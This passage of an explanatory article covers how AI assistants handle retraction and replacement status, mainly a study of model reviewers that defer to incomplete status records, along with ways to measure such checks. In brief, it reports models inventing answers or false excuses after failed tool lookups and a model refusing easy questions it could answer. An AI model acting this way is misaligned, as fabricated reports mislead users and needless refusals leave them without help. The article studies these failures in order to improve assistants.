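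A plain lookup can fill in the status, date and reason, but identifying the affected claim and the remaining evidence usually takes a search and some judgement. The record should keep these two groups of fields separate so that the model doesn't present its own assessment as part of the journal's notice. It should also list the registries the software checked, because Shah and colleagues found that models tend to defer to incomplete records too.

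## What happens when the registry shows nothing

When a lookup finds no retraction or replacement, either the source still stands or the registry hasn't recorded the change, and the assistant can't tell which from the result. Treating a source as current because of such a gap is false reassurance, and it can leave an assistant worse off than if it hadn't checked. Suppose an assistant has retrieved two technical standards with the same title, published a year apart. From the texts alone, it would probably suspect that the newer one replaced the older. If a status record then lists the older one as in force, the assistant may drop its suspicion even though it was correct.

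People make the same mistake with software they trust. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a system that warned about prescribing errors cut those errors by 58.8 percent when it worked. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7 percent more errors than they did without the system. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly rely too heavily on a machine most often when it classes a case as normal. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

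### A record with half its links removed

Shah and colleagues tested whether language models make this mistake when they review finished answers. They used 48 cases, taken from the RFC Editor's index, in which one internet standard had replaced another. Because the index is the publisher's own record, nobody had to judge which citations were out of date.

For each of the 48 cases, the researchers prepared four answers. The reviewing model received a question asking which document covers a topic on a given date, along with an answer citing one document. In one case, the topic was IPv6 in mobile networks. RFC 6312 came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

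| What the answer cites | Right verdict | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The replaced document, after its replacement | Flag | Missing an outdated citation |
| The successor, on the same date | Pass | Objecting to a current document |
| The replaced document, before its replacement | Pass | Flagging old documents without comparing dates |
| A different document that a newer one updated but did not replace | Pass | Flagging any document that has a newer relative |

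The answers with earlier dates were useful in a pilot. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 citations that were correct on their date. Adding two worked examples to its prompt cut those false alarms to 5.

In the main test, the reviewers saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts stating that one document had replaced the other, so the reviewers normally had to infer it. Most prompts also included a line from a status record. A reviewer got credit only if it gave the replacement as its reason for objecting to the answer, because a vague complaint wouldn't show that it had noticed the change.

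With a correct record, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 outdated citations, and the open-weight Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A plain lookup would also have caught all 48. The record also reduced false alarms. From the texts alone, the models wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated. With the record, Claude wrongly flagged 4 and the others flagged none.

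The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 links at random. The record now wrongly listed those 24 documents as "in force", although the reviewers could still read both texts.

### Catches lost to a silent record

The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each reviewer caught, first without any record and then with the damaged record presented in four ways.

| Reviewer | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
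|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When shown the "in force" line, every reviewer missed problems it had otherwise caught, and none caught any new ones. In 75 of the 77 misses, the reviewer passed the answer without any objection. Gemini caught a citation to RFC 1142 when it saw no record, but passed it when shown the line, although the newer document in its prompt was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

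The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the links. Catches fell from 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, from 22 to 4 for Gemini, from 19 to 12 for Claude and from 17 to 0 for Gemma. Twelve of the 24 links in this second selection were also in the first, so the two selections cover 36 separate cases.

"No replacement recorded" is true even when the record has a gap, and a careful developer might well choose it over "in force". This wording recovered few catches, and the small gains could be due to chance. Accurate wording therefore doesn't prevent false reassurance if the model still treats the record as complete.

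The explicit warning worked much better for three of the reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Claude returned to their text-only levels, and Gemini came within one catch of its own. Claude had lost only eight catches, too few for its improvement to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of the 48 documents that a newer document had only updated, and Gemini flagged 6, the same numbers as when they had only the texts. Claude's false alarms on these documents rose from 4 to 7. The record was right about all 48. The warning seems to have made the models disregard the record instead of weighing it against the texts in each case.

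### Why the reviewers accepted the record

Trusting the record was partly reasonable, since nothing in the original prompt indicated that it had gaps. Shah and colleagues think this trust fits the results better than another possible explanation, that a short, explicit status line outweighs a replacement the model must infer from two abstracts. The warning restored most of the catches even though it left the status line just as short and explicit. They don't claim to have found the cause.

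Some reviewers may have noticed the conflict but had no suitable way to report it. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 affected citations. Gemma chose it three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. Adding this option takes little effort, but with most of these models it would reveal few of the gaps.

Models may also examine an all-clear less closely than a warning. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave code-auditing models false notes from an analysis program. When the notes wrongly reported that a safety check was present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly reported a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and often found it. If status records have the same effect, omitting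 a real retraction would do more damage than listing a false one. This is uncertain, because two models in a small side test by Shah and colleagues also tended to follow records that wrongly listed a current rule as replaced.

### Looking up and reading separately

The software can run a plain lookup of the status record while the model reads only the texts, then flag the citation if either the lookup or the model finds a replacement.

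Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but their counts make it possible to calculate how it would have done. The lookup would catch the 24 citations whose links survived. The model would add whatever it caught from the texts alone among the other 24:

> total caught = 24 from the lookup + catches from the texts where the link is missing

For GPT-5.5, that is 24 + 23 = 47. The last column in each half of the table below is calculated this way rather than measured. The false alarms are wrong claims about status across all 144 correct answers.

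| Reviewer | Caught: damaged record in view | Caught: record with warning | Caught: lookup or separate reading | False alarms: damaged record in view | False alarms: record with warning | False alarms: lookup or separate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 | 47 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 46 | 47 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 | 41 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 29 | 37 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

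Using the damaged record alone would catch 24 with no false alarms. Gemma caught 23 when shown that record, so it added nothing. If the other random half of the links were deleted instead, the combined totals would be 48 for GPT-5.5, 46 for Gemini, 43 for Claude and 41 for Gemma.

For GPT-5.5 and Claude, separate reading catches no more than a warning does, and for Claude it raises four more false alarms. But it doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to a warning, which matters most for Gemma. The software also keeps everything the lookup catches, whatever the model concludes.

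Hiding the record seems safer than telling the model to ignore it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a low earlier score alongside a text to grade, and seven gave lower grades as a result. In a further test, a warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the overall effect. Liu and Gao had more success when a model separately checked each of the analysis program's claims against the code before the final verdict. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 percentage points for one model and by about half as much for a second, though the smaller gain could be chance.

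Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how many gaps the registry has. Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 citations. Fifty are to documents that have been replaced, and 100 are to documents that a newer one has updated but not replaced. At GPT-5.5's rates, separate reading would wrongly flag about 17 of those 100. If the registry lacks half of the 50 replacements, separate reading would catch about 24 that the lookup missed. If the registry lacks only two, separate reading would catch about two and still raise the same 17 false alarms.

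When reading alone raises a flag, the software should therefore check the publisher's page before warning the user. A false alarm then leads to just one more lookup. The software should also act on a flag only when the reason given is "replaced". When the reviewers could see both texts, they objected to 10 to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the correct successor, and almost none of those objections concerned status.

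Separate reading works only if the model has texts to compare. In the pilot, Gemini objected to all 24 outdated citations when it was given neither text, but it gave the right reason for only 11. If the registry doesn't link the old document to the newer one, the assistant has to search for the newer one and recognise it as the replacement. Recognising it is harder when the title has changed. Of the 15 replacements with clearly different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13 from the texts, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2.

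This method works poorly for retracted papers, because an unmarked copy usually contains no sign that the journal later retracted the paper. The equivalent independent check for a paper is to look at the journal's page or a second registry with its own source of notices.

### From reviewers to assistants

The test covers one collection of technical standards, where a replacement usually repeats much of the earlier document's title and abstract. Contracts and regulations can change more between versions, so models may catch fewer replacements by reading them. The test also covers only whole replacements, and links were deleted at random, whereas real registries have more gaps for some journals and for recent changes.

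Each test had only 24 affected citations, so the results depend heavily on which links were chosen. In the pilot, Claude lost 1 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts, but in the main test it lost 8 of 17. Differences of a few catches between models therefore mean little. The drop itself is more convincing because it appeared for all four models and both selections of links.

The models were also reviewing answers, not writing them. The last section described how outdated documents can overturn a writer's correct answer, but an empty result raises a different problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models access to commercial databases that return nothing when a search uses an unexpected term. In one database, a search for people with the seniority "vp" found 28,417 records, while a search for "vice_president" found none and produced no error.

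Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result of this kind, the models told the user that nothing existed in 41 percent and made up a figure in 12 percent. They tried another search term in only 11 runs, and it never worked. A status check can also return an empty result if the software sends a badly formatted DOI. The software should first confirm that the registry has a record of the paper, which is possible with Crossref but not with the Retraction Watch file.

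Clear failure signals from the lookup software help an AI assistant report failed lookups accurately. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that it couldn't use. With a typical system prompt, it never misreported failures that came with an error code. When the result had the status "ok" but the value was blacked out, it invented an answer or a false excuse 45 percent of the time. For empty results, the rate was 8 percent. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer cut the overall rate of misreporting from 14.1 to 0.87 percent.

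The wording of an empty result also affects how some models respond. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant pages from a search index and recorded how often models answered that they didn't know. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 25 percent of the time after an empty list and 34 percent after a message explaining that the index might lack the information. This rose to 70 percent when the message also suggested answering "unknown". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory regardless of the message. That sometimes works for general knowledge, but memory is unreliable for retractions. It is safer to have the software, rather than the model, write the sentence about status and add it to the answer.

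### Telling the user that nothing was found

A useful negative result includes the registry's name, the date of the check (or of the local copy) and what the registry doesn't cover. The table gives example wordings for the vinegar trial as it stood on 3 June 2025, after the published criticism but before the retraction, and for some other cases. Some details are invented.

| Situation | Misleading | Better |
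|---|---|---|
| The registry lists no retraction | "This trial has been verified and is still valid." | "The Retraction Watch database listed no retraction of this trial on 3 June 2025. It can miss recent notices and doesn't assess the results, which a research integrity consultant has criticised." |
| No record matches the paper | "This paper has not been retracted." | "I couldn't match this paper to a Crossref record, so I don't know its status." |
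| A drug label has no boxed warning | "This drug has no serious warnings." | "The US label for this brand had no boxed warning on DailyMed today. Other sections list serious risks, and labels in other countries may differ." |
| The registry lists no amendment | "This is the current law." | "The consolidated text dated 1 March shows no change to this clause. It may not include amendments made since then." |
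| The registry and the texts conflict | "This standard is in force." | "The registry lists this standard as in force, but a newer one has the same title and may have replaced it. I couldn't confirm this with the publisher." |

"I found no problems" is too vague even when it is true, because a reader may think it covers the quality of the study. The warning "Databases may be incomplete" applies to every answer and gives the reader nothing to act on. If the assistant names the specific gap, such as retractions too recent to be in the registry, the reader knows to check the journal's page.

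Careful wording doesn't replace a further check that the assistant could run itself. Li and colleagues point out that a hedge passes the problem to a user who has less information than the model. If the answer concerns a drug dose and the assistant can open the publisher's page with one request, it should do so before writing the caveat. For a casual question with a clean result, it can leave out the status sentence, provided it doesn't describe the source as checked or verified.

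## How to measure whether status checks work

A company can easily count how many lookups its assistant runs, but the count is weak evidence of whether users are better off. A check helps someone only if five steps all succeed. The table shows what happens at each step to 1,000 answers that rely on a source whose status has changed. The rates are invented, and each applies only to the answers that passed the previous step.

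| Step | Success rate | Answers left | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check runs | 90% | 900 | The draft names no paper, so no rule triggers a lookup |
| The software finds the matching record | 80% | 720 | It looks up the preprint and misses the journal article |
| The record is correct | 95% | 684 | The registry doesn't show a recent retraction |
| The model changes the answer correctly | 70% | 479 | It adds a link and keeps the old figure |
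| The reader acts on the new answer | 50% | 239 | The reader skips the warning |

The first four rates multiply to about 0.48 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7). A report on lookups alone would show 90 percent success, although fewer than half of the answers improved. The separate rates also show which improvements would help most. Running the check every time would raise corrected answers from 479 to 532, while getting the model to use 90 percent of correct records properly would raise them to 616.

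Success at one step is a poor predictor of success at the next. *RAGFlip* (2026) measured this for ordinary document search by examining cases where a new search system lost a relevant passage that the old one had found. Depending on the system, only 15 to 21 percent of those losses turned a right answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had already answered wrongly with the old system's passages. A team that measured only the search step would have greatly overestimated the damage to answers.

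### An experiment with four conditions

The chain covers only answers that should change, so it can't measure whether checks make good answers worse. A team can test this by asking the same model the same questions under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No check | The question and any retrieved sources | The starting point |
| Dummy lookup | The same, plus a registry reply with no status information, such as the journal's subject area | The effect of having a lookup at all |
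| Correct record | The same, plus the true status, date and reason | The most a check could achieve with this model |
| Record with gaps | The same, but with half of the changes deleted from the registry | The harm from false reassurance |

The dummy lookup is needed because having a tool can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't need it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models got 98.2 percent right with no tool, but only 63.5 percent when they had a tool on a related subject that couldn't answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases. For example, it no longer named the instrument that measures wind speed, and instead replied that it could only provide weather information.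 The scores of GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed.

Extra text can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding a French-English vocabulary list to English test questions improved a small French model's scores by 2.33 percentage points, while adding unrelated text improved them by 2.60 points. If the researchers hadn't tested the unrelated text, they might have attributed the gain to the vocabulary list.

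The dummy reply should match the real record in length and layout, but it shouldn't include "no retraction found", because models tend to treat that as confirmation that nothing is wrong.

### Choosing the questions

The test needs three groups of questions. In the first, the source's status has changed and the answer should change too. In the second, the status has changed but other evidence still supports the answer. In the third, the status hasn't changed. Without the second group, a model that drops every conclusion linked to a retracted paper would get a perfect score.

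Recent retractions make good test items because models are less likely to have been trained on them. The 119 papers that the journal *Bioengineered* retracted in October 2026 would supply plenty, but they shouldn't dominate the test. Retraction Watch reports that Clarivate removed the journal from Web of Science in May 2025 and that its publisher suspended new submissions that July. A model might therefore treat everything in *Bioengineered* as unreliable, just as chatbots did with sound papers by Joachim Boldt. Pairing each retracted paper with an unretracted one from the same journal, year and topic would reveal this bias. The internet-standards study used matched controls for the same reason.

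Famous papers shouldn't dominate the test set, because a test based only on famous retractions could measure how well the news covered them rather than whether the assistant checks their status. Aaron Tay first tried eight research tools on a well-publicised retraction, which some flagged, and then repeated the test with an obscure paper.

### Keeping the comparison fair

A test of status checks should compare conditions that differ only in the status information. Gracia did this by showing five models both the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asking which applied. The models chose the corrected wording 53 percent of the time, and naming the act didn't help. When labels gave each passage's date and marked it as the original or the correction, the figure rose to 93 percent. The test was easy because the labels nearly stated the answer, but it isolates their effect.

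Gracia also showed each pair in both orders. Without labels, the four larger models picked the second passage in 82 to 95 percent of cases, regardless of which wording it contained. If the corrected wording had always come second, this preference would have looked like very good knowledge of the law.

The team should run all four conditions over the same period, in random order, because results can shift from day to day. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted a wrong colour code in a record and asked Claude Opus 5 for the code. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 conversations on 9 August and in 7 of 24 on 13 August, with the same model name and settings. Chance may explain the drop, since one statistical test gave a p-value of 0.08 and another gave 0.02. But a team that had installed a fix between those dates could easily have credited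 the fix with halving the errors.

For a baseline, the team should run a plain lookup on the same items. If the model with a record detects no more changes than the lookup, it doesn't improve detection, and the team can concentrate on how well it rewrites answers.

### Scoring the answers

A status check can change an answer without improving it. Suppose a model writes that vinegar leads to a loss of 6 to 8 kilograms, then receives the retraction record. A grader could classify its new answer as follows.

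| New answer | Classification |
|---|---|
| A loss of about 1 kilogram, with an explanation of the retraction | Correct change |
| 6 to 8 kilograms, "although the journal has retracted this trial" | Caveat only |
| 6 to 8 kilograms, with a link to the journal's page | Citation only |
| No effect on weight, "because the trial was retracted" | Overreaction |

The caveat has some value, since a careful reader may disregard the figure. The link alone has much less value, because the reader has to open it to learn that anything is wrong. Many scoring systems don't clearly distinguish these outcomes. DrugAudit's source weights, for instance, reward an authoritative citation separately from whether the answer is right. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a retraction-aware score that counts retracted work a system uses as support without a warning. This score would detect the third answer in the table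 but not the second.

Graders should also require the model to give the right reason for its objection, as in the internet-standards study. An objection that the vinegar trial had "too few participants" shouldn't count, because the model might say the same of a sound trial. Wrong reasons may be common, as they were in Thelwall's test of offline models.

Ideally, the graders don't know which condition produced each answer, but even then they will disagree on some answers. When two PhD students labelled 200 answers for Ahmed and colleagues as current, outdated or unclear, they agreed on only 76 percent, and a third person settled the remaining 48. An automatic grader then matched the final labels 92.5 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between conditions. But if a check changes only 3 percent of answers, grading errors could outnumber the real changes,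 so people should review every answer whose score changed.

### Counting helpful and harmful changes

The net effect subtracts the answers that the check made worse from those it made better:

> net effect = (wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong) ÷ all answers tested

The table gives invented results for 120 questions, comparing no check with a correct record.

| Questions | Number | Right without the check | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right with the check |
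|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status changed, answer should change | 40 | 8 | 21 | 0 | 29 |
| Status changed, answer should stay | 40 | 34 | 1 | 4 | 31 |
| Status unchanged | 40 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 34 |
| **Total** | **120** | **78** | **22** | **6** | **94** |

The net effect is (22 − 6) ÷ 120, or 13 percentage points. The team would repeat the calculation with the dummy lookup in place of no check to separate the effect of the record from the effect of having a lookup.

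Every question appears in both conditions, so the team can use the exact McNemar test, a paired test that ignores the 92 questions whose score stayed the same. If the check made no difference overall, each of the other 28 would be equally likely to improve or worsen. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would then happen by chance about 0.4 percent of the time, so the overall gain is probably real.

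The harm in the middle row is much less certain, since a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen by chance 38 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues note that at least six answers must change, all in the same direction, for this test to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. The team should count each question once, even if it asks the model several times. Some repetition still helps separate changes in wording from changes in substance. When Shah and colleagues accidentally repeated one set of 72 prompts, 30 replies changed but only one detection did.

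The overturned-answer measure counts only answers that were right without the check. On this measure, the harm rate is 6 of 78, or 8 percent. Restricting the count this way can leave a small sample. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of notes that AI agents save for later tasks, had only 16 comparisons that involved a useful note and a question the model already got right. It could therefore have detected harm only if harm occurred in at least 44 percent of such cases.

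### From a balanced test to everyday use

A test with equal groups can fail to show that a check does harm in practice. Suppose only 1 percent of everyday questions rely on a source whose status has changed, and half of those answers should change as a result. Of every 10,000 answers, 50 should then change, and at the rates in the table the check would improve about 26 of them. It would spoil about 4 of the 50 that should stay the same despite the changed status, and 495 of the 9,900 whose sources hadn't changed.

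The 495 is based on two spoiled answers out of 40, so the true number could be far smaller or larger. A better estimate needs many more questions with unchanged sources. If 3,000 of them produced no harmful changes, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 percent, or 10 answers in 10,000.

An easier solution is to leave the model's input as it was when the lookup finds no change. The check then can't make those answers worse, unless the software has matched the wrong record or just having a tool available affects the model's performance.

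### Consensus before and after it added retraction data

The closest thing to a real-world test of a status check is MIT Technology Review's comparison of the research tool Consensus at two dates. In June 2025, the journalists asked it questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers, and it cited 18 of them. Its cofounder, Christian Salem, said that "until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". The company then began combining data from publishers, other data suppliers, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In an August test of the same papers, Consensus cited five.

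Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Even if Consensus hadn't cited three of the five August papers in June, the paired test would give a p-value of about 0.004.

The new data probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much. Companies often change their search rankings and underlying models, and a change between June and August could also have affected the results. August results for Elicit, Perplexity or Ai2 ScholarQA could have shown whether tools without new retraction data changed too, but the article gives none. Testing the same 21 papers both times made the results easier to compare, but doesn't show whether the improvement extends to other retractions.

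The count also measures only whether a tool cites retracted papers. A tool that stopped citing a retracted paper might still repeat its conclusion from another source, or might stop citing sound papers too. Consensus could settle these questions by running its current system with and without the retraction data on the same day, using new retracted papers and matched sound ones.

A spot check is even weaker evidence of how often a tool fails. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a trial of SciSpace, Consensus and Elicit with a single breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. One paper can reveal a fault, but a tool that handles it well may still fail on others.

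### Whether researchers act on a notice

The last step depends on people, and trials with researchers suggest that it may be the weakest. The largest trial tested RetractoBot, a system that automatically emails authors who have cited a retracted paper. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly assigned 15,921 retracted papers to two groups. In early 2024, RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group, and none about papers in the other.

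Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6 percent hadn't known about any of the retractions listed in the emails. Over a year of follow-up, however, the two groups of papers received new citations at almost the same rate. The estimated difference was −0.007 (95 percent confidence interval, −0.055 to 0.041).

This doesn't show that the recipients ignored the emails. The trial counted all new citations of each paper, including those by researchers who had never cited it before and so got no email. Many recipients may also have had no reason to cite the paper again. DeVito and colleagues suggest that warnings in reference managers may already have an effect, which would make any further benefit harder to detect. An assistant's warning could work better because it would reach the person about to use the paper, but the trial didn't test that.

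In a smaller trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues asked people to correct work they had already published. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that relied on 27 retracted trials in osteoporosis and neurology, and judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the publications. They sent emails about 86 of the publications and got replies concerning 44, but a year later only 9 had been corrected. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40 to 62 percent but did not produce more corrections. Whether the findings were likely to change also made no difference to corrections.

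Emails went out for every publication in that comparison, so the trial can't show how many authors would have made corrections anyway. It does show that replies are a poor proxy for corrections. Similarly, a user who thanks an assistant for a warning may still take the vinegar.

Published notices may do little if nobody draws attention to them. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes an analysis of 172 clinical trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 and attached other notices to 79. Citations of papers with and without notices rose and fell similarly, peaking 45 to 65 months after publication. The notices took an average of five years to appear, so many came when citations were about to decline anyway. The researchers think the result applies widely because the papers appeared in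 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions, is less sure.

Reaching authors earlier might have more effect. *FLoRA-Notify* describes a planned randomised trial of notifying preprint authors about attempts to replicate studies, while many of them can still revise their manuscripts.

### What clinicians do with drug alerts

Hospitals have far more experience with automatic warnings. Their prescribing software alerts a doctor when two drugs may interact, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these alerts. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimates the rate at 90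 percent.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). If they did, many of the alerts that look like failures worked. But clicking a reason is easy, and the software can't detect whether the doctor followed through.

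Other overrides are correct because the alert was useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts from another hospital system and judged only 7.3 percent clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the typical alert was probably more relevant. Across the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret until someone judges whether each alert warranted a response.

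Clinicians accept some targeted alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. They accepted 40 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and 96 percent of the rest. Clinicians may have known from past use that the patient tolerated the drug, or they may have found an established treatment harder to change. Someone who has relied on a paper for years could similarly resist a warning about its status.

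Even when an alert changes a prescription, the patient may not benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed what they prescribed, but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The interval for harmful interactions ran from 44 percent lower odds to 34 percent higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. A broader evidence review, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, links prescribing software with fewer medication errors. The two findings are compatible because the broader review covers many kinds of decision support, not just interaction alerts.

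Chatbot users differ from doctors in a hospital, and a sentence in an answer is easier to overlook than a window that blocks an order. A developer can measure the effect of a status sentence by randomly showing volunteers an answer with or without it, then asking what they would do. For the vinegar question, volunteers could say how much weight they would expect to lose and whether they would try vinegar. Asking only whether they noticed the warning wouldn't show whether it changed their decisions. The test should also include sound papers, because a warning that makes people distrust all research would otherwise look like a success.

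### Monitoring after release

A status check that passes its tests can stop working later, when a registry changes its data format or the company installs a new model. Watching ordinary traffic is a slow way to detect such a failure. Journals now retract about 2 papers per 1,000 each year, according to an estimate by the researcher Anton Sokolov in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). If a similar share of an assistant's references were to retracted papers, a reviewer would have to read about 500 references, on average, to find one.

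The company can measure whether status checks work by sending the assistant questions from test accounts. The questions are worded like those of real users, and their answers depend on known retractions. No member of the public receives the answers. Unlike the hourly registry lookups described earlier, these questions test every step up to the final answer.

At the rates in the first table, 200 planted questions a week would produce about 96 correctly changed answers. Chance would typically move that total by about 7 in either direction, so a fall to 75 would be worth investigating. Evaluators can then use the logs to find which step failed. In a normal week, the software would run 180 checks and find 144 matching records, about 137 of them correct. If it ran 180 checks but found only 110 records, the likely cause would be the matching software or the registry, and retraining the model wouldn't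 help.

For each planted question, the log should record the draft answer, the identifier the software looked up, the registry's reply, the date of any local copy and the final answer. If it records only "check completed", reviewers can't tell a clean result from a failed match. For real users, the company can protect privacy by keeping only the identifiers and results.

Some planted questions should stay the same so that results are comparable over time. Others should change every month, because developers may tune the system to the fixed ones and later models may learn them in training. The new questions can use recently retracted papers, with a limit on how many come from one journal. The set should also include sound papers, so that testers can detect a rise in false alarms as well as a fall in the number of retracted papers caught.

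The company can test status checks on real questions without withholding them from any user. For a small random sample of questions, the software generates one answer with the check and one without, and shows the user only the checked answer. Graders then compare the two. This takes extra computation, but both answers come from the same model at the same moment, unlike in a before-and-after comparison.

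If many users dismiss a particular warning, the warning may be wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that appeared by accident when an outpatient provider opened a patient's record, so staff were right to dismiss it. When users keep rejecting a retraction warning, the company should first check that the software has matched the right paper.
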